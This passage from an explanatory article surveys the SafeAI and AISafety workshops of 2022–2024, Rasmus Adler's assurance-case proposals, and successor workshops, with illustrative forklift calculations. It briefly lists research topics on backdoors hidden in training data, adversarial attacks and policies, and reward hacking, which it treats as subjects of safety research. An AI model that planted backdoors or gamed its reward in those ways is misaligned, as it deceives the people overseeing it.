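Adler and Kläs soon recommended assurance cases to auditors and standard-setters. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which came out of the German project ExamAI, they proposed building a machine's assurance case from its suppliers' assurance cases. The manufacturer checks that each component's guarantees meet the other components' demands. Any assumption that no component can fulfill becomes a restriction on the machine's use. They also recommended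 assurance cases in KAN's *Safety in AI systems*. KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardization. SAFECOMP's *Program* (2022) lists another paper by the five people who wrote the AISafety paper and Roman Gansch of Bosch, on designs for handling a perception model's uncertainty while the model runs.

Adler co-wrote *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) with staff of two German federal agencies. The paper responds to new European law on AI and machinery, including a regulation that applies to machines from January 2027. Adler and his co-authors see no argument in these laws for why meeting the requirements would make a machine safe, and they think assurance cases could supply one. They cite the 2021 structure as an alternative to AMLAS, a popular method for building assurance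 cases for machine learning. They object that AMLAS splits "sufficiently safe" into claims such as "sufficiently good training data" and "sufficiently correct model". How good the data must be depends on the model and vice versa, so nobody can check either claim alone.

Wolny and colleagues also have a better answer to the problem of the first truck. Manufacturers would start with a few machines under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done, and use the field data to test the assumptions in the assurance case. As the argument grew stronger, they could sell more machines with less supervision. Wolny and colleagues write that it is still an open question how to combine the existing methods for this.

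In 2025 Adler and his new co-authors conceded that there is little empirical evidence for the value of assurance cases, but replied that this is true of many engineering methods because the experiments are so expensive. They also knew of no detailed assurance case for AI in machinery, four years after the forklift example. Kläs and colleagues had planned in 2022 to try their structure on several real applications. Adler and his new co-authors were asking readers to suggest a suitable machine so that they could build an open example for others to criticize.

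The publication list *Rasmus Adler*, on csauthors.net, includes no follow-up to the formula, but it stops in 2025 and leaves out the paper with the federal agencies. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) still saw the same gap. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, they also recommend assurance cases for AI safety components in machinery, and report that certification bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic way of assessing these components.

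## What the workshops covered in 2022, 2023 and 2024

The workshops covered more than assurance cases. The three editions that listed Adler as a reviewer accepted 69 contributions in total. The 2022 figures come from a report by SafeAI's organizers, which Aha, Alderucci and colleagues published with reports from other AAAI workshops, and the later figures come from the prefaces.

| | SafeAI 2022 | SafeAI 2023 | AISafety 2024 |
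|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Online | Washington, DC | Jeju, South Korea |
| Submissions | 53 | 48 | 11 |
| Full papers | 18 | 17 | 8 |
| Posters | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Talks accepted as submissions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share accepted | 62% | 58% | 73% |
| Thematic sessions | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The drop from 48 submissions to 11 is weak evidence of a change in interest in the subject, because the figures come from two different series. SafeAI's submissions rose from 33 in 2019 to 44 in 2021 and then stayed around 50. Pedroza, Chen and colleagues report in *The IJCAI-23 joint workshop on artificial intelligence safety and safe reinforcement learning* that AISafety shared its 2023 edition with another workshop. The joint event lasted two days. In 2024 AISafety ran on its own again, for one day.

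### Ten minutes, then an argument

The organizers used an unusual timetable to get people from different fields talking. Each speaker had ten minutes to present a full paper. A discussant then criticized the session's papers, and everybody debated them. In the 2021 call, on CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2021* page, the organizers told speakers not to worry about the short slot, because a talk can "at best, be an advert for the paper". They added that longer talks might alienate part of an interdisciplinary audience.

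Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned in their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, that with so many perspectives present it was probably possible to "harshly criticise any paper here today". They asked participants to be critical but constructive.

Only the 2022 program names the discussants. It lists 11, including five organizers but not Adler. SafeAI's published schedule also gives the length of each session, so readers can work out how much time remained for debate if every speaker took ten minutes.

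| Session in 2022 | Papers | Discussants | Minutes left for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, fairness and value alignment | 3 | León (Imperial College London), Mallah (Future of Life Institute) | 25 |
| Interpretability and accountability | 2 | He (University College London), Dobbe (TU Delft) | 5 |
| Robustness and uncertainty | 4 | Huang (University of Liverpool), Castillo-Effen (Lockheed Martin) | 30 |
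| Safe reinforcement learning | 4 | Bucknall (Uppsala University), Burden (University of Cambridge), Pedroza (CEA LIST) | 30 |
| Testing and assessment | 3 | Johnson (Naval Postgraduate School), Hernández-Orallo (Universitat Politècnica de València) | 25 |

Some of these pairings look like deliberate attempts to mix the fields. The discussants in the reinforcement learning session were Ben Bucknall, who had a poster on near-term AI as an existential risk factor, John Burden, who had worked on negative side effects, and Gabriel Pedroza, who had a poster on engineering safety-critical systems. In the accountability session, Hal Ashton presented a paper on legal culpability for side effects. John McDermid, a safety engineer, chaired the session, and Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety, was one of the discussants. Two people from the engineering side were therefore responsible for discussing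 a problem that AI safety researchers had made prominent. Unfortunately, the session had only about five minutes for debate.

The robustness session was less of a test. Both discussants were organizers, and Xiaowei Huang had co-written one of the four papers. Pascal Gerber wrote another, on uncertainty estimates from decision trees, with Lisa Jöckel and Michael Kläs, Adler's co-authors on the assurance case papers.

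Debate took up just under two hours of the two-day program, and presentations of two research projects took up three hours. The projects were EnnCore, a British project on guaranteeing the safety of neural networks, and Confiance.ai, a large, mostly French program to build software for engineering trustworthy AI.

### SafeAI 2022: a talk at midnight

In his own talk, Dobbe made the most direct appeal for the fields to combine. According to the abstract on SafeAI's *Speakers* page, he applied seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to recent AI accidents. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the organizations that run it, not of any single component. Dobbe concluded that AI needs institutional controls and a culture in which the people affected can report hazards, and offered this as a way to broaden "more technical conceptions of AI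 safety".

For the forklift, this approach would mean asking who can stop the truck, whether workers report near misses, and whether a delivery quota discourages them from doing so. Improving the reward function would not resolve these questions. The talk began at 8:00 UTC, which is midnight in California, so some alignment researchers who could have used it probably missed it live.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that researchers still lacked a systematic way to define and measure misalignment. She proposed taking a mathematical model of how strongly human populations disagree and extending it to populations that include machines, which was still work in progress. Bonnie Johnson spoke about how AI systems that advise soldiers on using weapons can fail. These three talks seem to be the ones the organizers accepted as submissions, since Dobbe described the abstract as a "technical talk proposal".

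Both keynotes were about evidence for engineers. Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia argued that test coverage for a neural network should measure how well the tests cover the data the network is meant to handle. Measures that ignore those data can waste effort and mislead engineers about how thorough the testing was. Dwyer's argument addresses part of the complaint about neuron coverage in Adler's 2021 paper, but not the question of how much coverage is enough. Ganesh Pai of NASA talked about certifying machine learning for aircraft, including ongoing work on "dynamic assurance cases".

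Ann-Katrin Reuel and three co-authors used adaptive stress testing, an automated search for situations in which a system fails, to find paths that lead autonomous systems into ethical dilemmas. The best paper was about "shielding" for reinforcement learning, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Shielding is closely related to the runtime measures Adler worked on.

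The program included 16 of the 18 full papers, and dblp lists 14 in the proceedings. Some authors probably withdrew their papers or preferred to publish elsewhere.

### SafeAI 2023: what the 28 papers were about

Pedroza and colleagues list all 28 papers from the February 2023 edition under nine session headings. The headings overlap, and one covers learning, explainability, accuracy and "policy alignment", so the table below sorts the papers by title instead. A paper counts as alignment if its title is about the reward or goals a system learns, and as assurance if it is about assuring a system's safety or assessing its trustworthiness. It counts as robustness if its title is about attacks, uncertainty, or corrupted, altered or unfamiliar data. A paper whose title fits both assurance and robustness goes under assurance.

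| Subject | Full papers | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and uncertainty | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Assurance and certification | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Alignment and reward learning | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 5 |

More than half of the papers were about robustness, which both groups care about and many machine learning researchers outside them also study. Typical papers covered backdoors hidden in training data, adversarial attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, and faster ways to train networks that resist attack. The five papers in the last row covered driving datasets, AI incidents, monitoring, machine learning engineering and safe reinforcement learning.

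Two papers on reinforcement learning agents mention both assurance and uncertainty in their titles. Moving them would leave four papers under assurance and 17 under robustness. The alignment count is low under any reasonable rule, but it understates how many alignment researchers took part. For example, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both known for alignment work, co-wrote a paper on adversarial policies that is counted here under robustness.

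The two reinforcement learning papers, both co-written by Karsten Roscher, are among the better signs that ideas were moving. Roscher's two contributions to SafeAI 2022 were on compressing image networks and detecting unfamiliar inputs, which are ordinary concerns for engineers of perception systems. The reinforcement learning papers, a year later, were on how to assure an agent that learns by trial and error, the kind of system AI safety researchers usually have in mind. The workshop may not have caused this change, since one of the papers had co-authors from outside Roscher's earlier teams and industry has its own reasons to be interested in reinforcement learning.

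### Transferring assurance

Chiara Picardi, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Ibrahim Habli wrote *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Suppose a manufacturer has a finished assurance case for a forklift in one warehouse, and a second customer orders the same truck. Engineers would want to transfer some of the assurance, because starting again would be expensive and reusing the whole case would be reckless.

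The brake tests still apply if the second floor has as much grip and the loads are no heavier, but the evidence for the learned component is harder to reuse. In the earlier illustration, 3,000 test scenes without a failure supported an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If 10% of scenes in the second warehouse look different, and the engineer assumes that the component may fail in all of them, the limit rises to about 10%.

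She doesn't have to repeat all 3,000 tests, however. If she collects 300 independent scenes of the new kind and the component passes them all, she can limit its failure rate on those scenes to about 1%. The overall limit is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. She recovers most of the assurance lost in the move with a tenth as many tests as before. (This example is illustrative and doesn't come from Picardi and her co-authors.) The method works only if she knows which scenes are new, and she may overlook a difference that affects the network but not a person.

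### Learning rewards from several teachers

The paper most clearly about alignment was *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Peter Barnett, Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato and Stuart Russell. In reward learning, people often compare two examples of a machine's behavior and choose the better one, and a program infers a reward that would explain their choices. In active learning, the program selects the questions, and when there are several teachers, it may also matter whom it asks.

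A standard model of such choices assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more. If *d* is the difference in value between options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where β measures how consistent the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and a very large β describes somebody who never picks the worse option.

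A somewhat unreliable teacher can be more informative than a perfectly consistent one. Suppose the forklift can pass a worker slowly or quickly, and the teachers prefer slowly. A perfectly consistent teacher picks the slow pass every time, whether it is slightly better or much better, so even a thousand answers show only the direction of the preference. A teacher with β = 1 picks the slow pass about 60% of the time if *d* is 0.4 and about 95% of the time if *d* is 3, so repeated answers also show how strong the preference is. The strength matters because the forklift has to balance the worker's safety against late deliveries.

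The program needs an accurate estimate of how unreliable the teacher is, though. If it uses β = 1 when the teacher's real β is 0.5, it will infer a preference half as strong as the true one, and the forklift will drive past people too fast. These numbers are again only an illustration.

Both lines of work would apply if the truck learned from teachers in one warehouse what counts as passing too close, and then moved to another. A safety engineer should ask whether what it learned is still valid there, and what evidence would show that. None of the 28 titles is about this question. The closest is *REVEALE*, the other alignment paper, which covered both learning rewards and verifying them.

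The two alignment papers and the six assurance papers have no author in common. The organizers put the alignment papers in the first session and the assurance case papers in the third, so their authors did not take part in the same debate. But Paterson and Russell both sat on the program committee with Adler.

### General intelligence and regional trains

The invited program had the same split. Russell, Mark Nitzberg and Song-Chun Zhu, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, held a panel on AGI and alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens gave a talk on safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains. A train runs on a fixed track, so engineers can write down where it will go and most of what it must detect there. Adler's failure-rate formula needs a scope defined in this way, which AGI does not have.

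A second panel, on Confiance.ai, had speakers from Thales, Valeo and the French research agency CEA, so each panel drew on only one side. Putting Rothfelder on the AGI panel, or Russell on the one about industrial AI, would have forced the kind of conversation the founders wanted. People could attend everything and talk between sessions, but the preface would not record those conversations. The other invited talk, by Vincent Conitzer, was on the foundations of cooperative AI, which is about getting AI agents to cooperate.

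### AISafety 2024: the engineers' edition

For the August 2024 edition, Pedroza and colleagues added two questions to the workshop's list, on how to evaluate AI safety and how to safeguard generative AI and large language models. They also announced a special focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight titles mentions it, and none is about alignment or learning rewards.

Several papers extended familiar reliability methods to neural networks. One was on "N-version" machine learning for autonomous vehicles. In N-version designs, engineers run several separately built versions of a component and compare their outputs, so the system can still be right when one version is wrong. This helps only to the extent that the versions make different mistakes, and networks trained on similar data often make the same ones. Another paper, *Global Clipper*, was in a session on noise and soft errors,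 which are random hardware faults such as a flipped bit in memory.

The session on generative AI had two papers, one on recognizing text unlike a language model's training data and the other on telling AI-written text from human text. Neither deals with a model that pursues the wrong goal. One keynote covered a certification case study for machine learning in aviation from start to finish, and the other reported the findings of Confiance.ai, which had now been on the program in all three years. The remaining invited talk was on AI policy and disability.

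The format still included discussants and joint debates, but there was no alignment paper for the engineers to criticize. So the best evidence of exchange comes from 2022, when the organizers assigned discussants across fields, though time was short even then.

### What came next

AISafety seems to have stopped after Jeju. It is missing from IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 and 2026, although the numbering of the 2026 list skips one number. The organizers may have had trouble justifying another edition after receiving 11 submissions.

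SafeAI seems to have ended earlier, with the 2023 edition, although it was still attracting plenty of papers. It is not among the workshops AAAI listed for 2024 or 2025. The series website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still lists the Washington edition as upcoming. A return in 2026 is possible but looks unlikely. The organizers do not seem to have explained why either series stopped.

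WAISE, the engineers' workshop that preceded both, has lasted longer. Its ninth edition is scheduled for September 22, 2026, at SafeComp in Valencia. Safety engineers already gather at SafeComp, which helps the workshop but also makes it a less natural place for AI researchers.

Two new workshops at IJCAI took up parts of the old program in August 2026. One of them, RobustifAI, was about making generative AI reliable and safe. Its listed organizers include Huang, a founder of SafeAI, and Eike Möhlmann of the German Aerospace Center's institute for systems engineering.

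The first Workshop on Safe Physical AI, planned for two days in Bremen, was closer to the original idea. Its organizers wanted to bring together researchers from robotics, AI safety, planning and governance, and asked for work "bridging classical robot safety and statistical learning". The page for the IJCAI workshop lists Michael Fisher, who works on verifying autonomous systems, and Justin Shenk of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on its committee. One organizer, Nico Hochgeschwender, had co-written a paper for SafeAI 2022. The preliminary schedule gave each short paper seven minutes for the talk and seven for questions, a slightly larger share for discussion than at SafeAI in 2022, but included no discussant to open the discussion.

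Another workshop called SafeAI met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). It shares little with the older series except the name and some topics. UAI's *Workshops* (2025) calls it the "1st Workshop on Safe AI", and neither of its two organizers, Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology and Stiven Schwanz Dias of the aircraft maker Embraer, had organized the older series. It had no formal proceedings, according to its *call for papers*.

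Some of the people and content overlapped. The program published by SafeAI in Rio includes a talk by Paul Miller on applying a safety and assurance method to unmanned ground vehicles, and two papers co-written by Conitzer, the 2023 invited speaker. But Conitzer's papers were on games played with imperfect memory, and another paper was on recognizing cattle brands. For the second edition, planned for Amsterdam in August 2026, SafeAI (2026) announced a focus on AI agents, with reward hacking among the topics and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind as an invited speaker. Pechenizkiy was again a chair, with a new team, and none of them had organized the AAAI series either.
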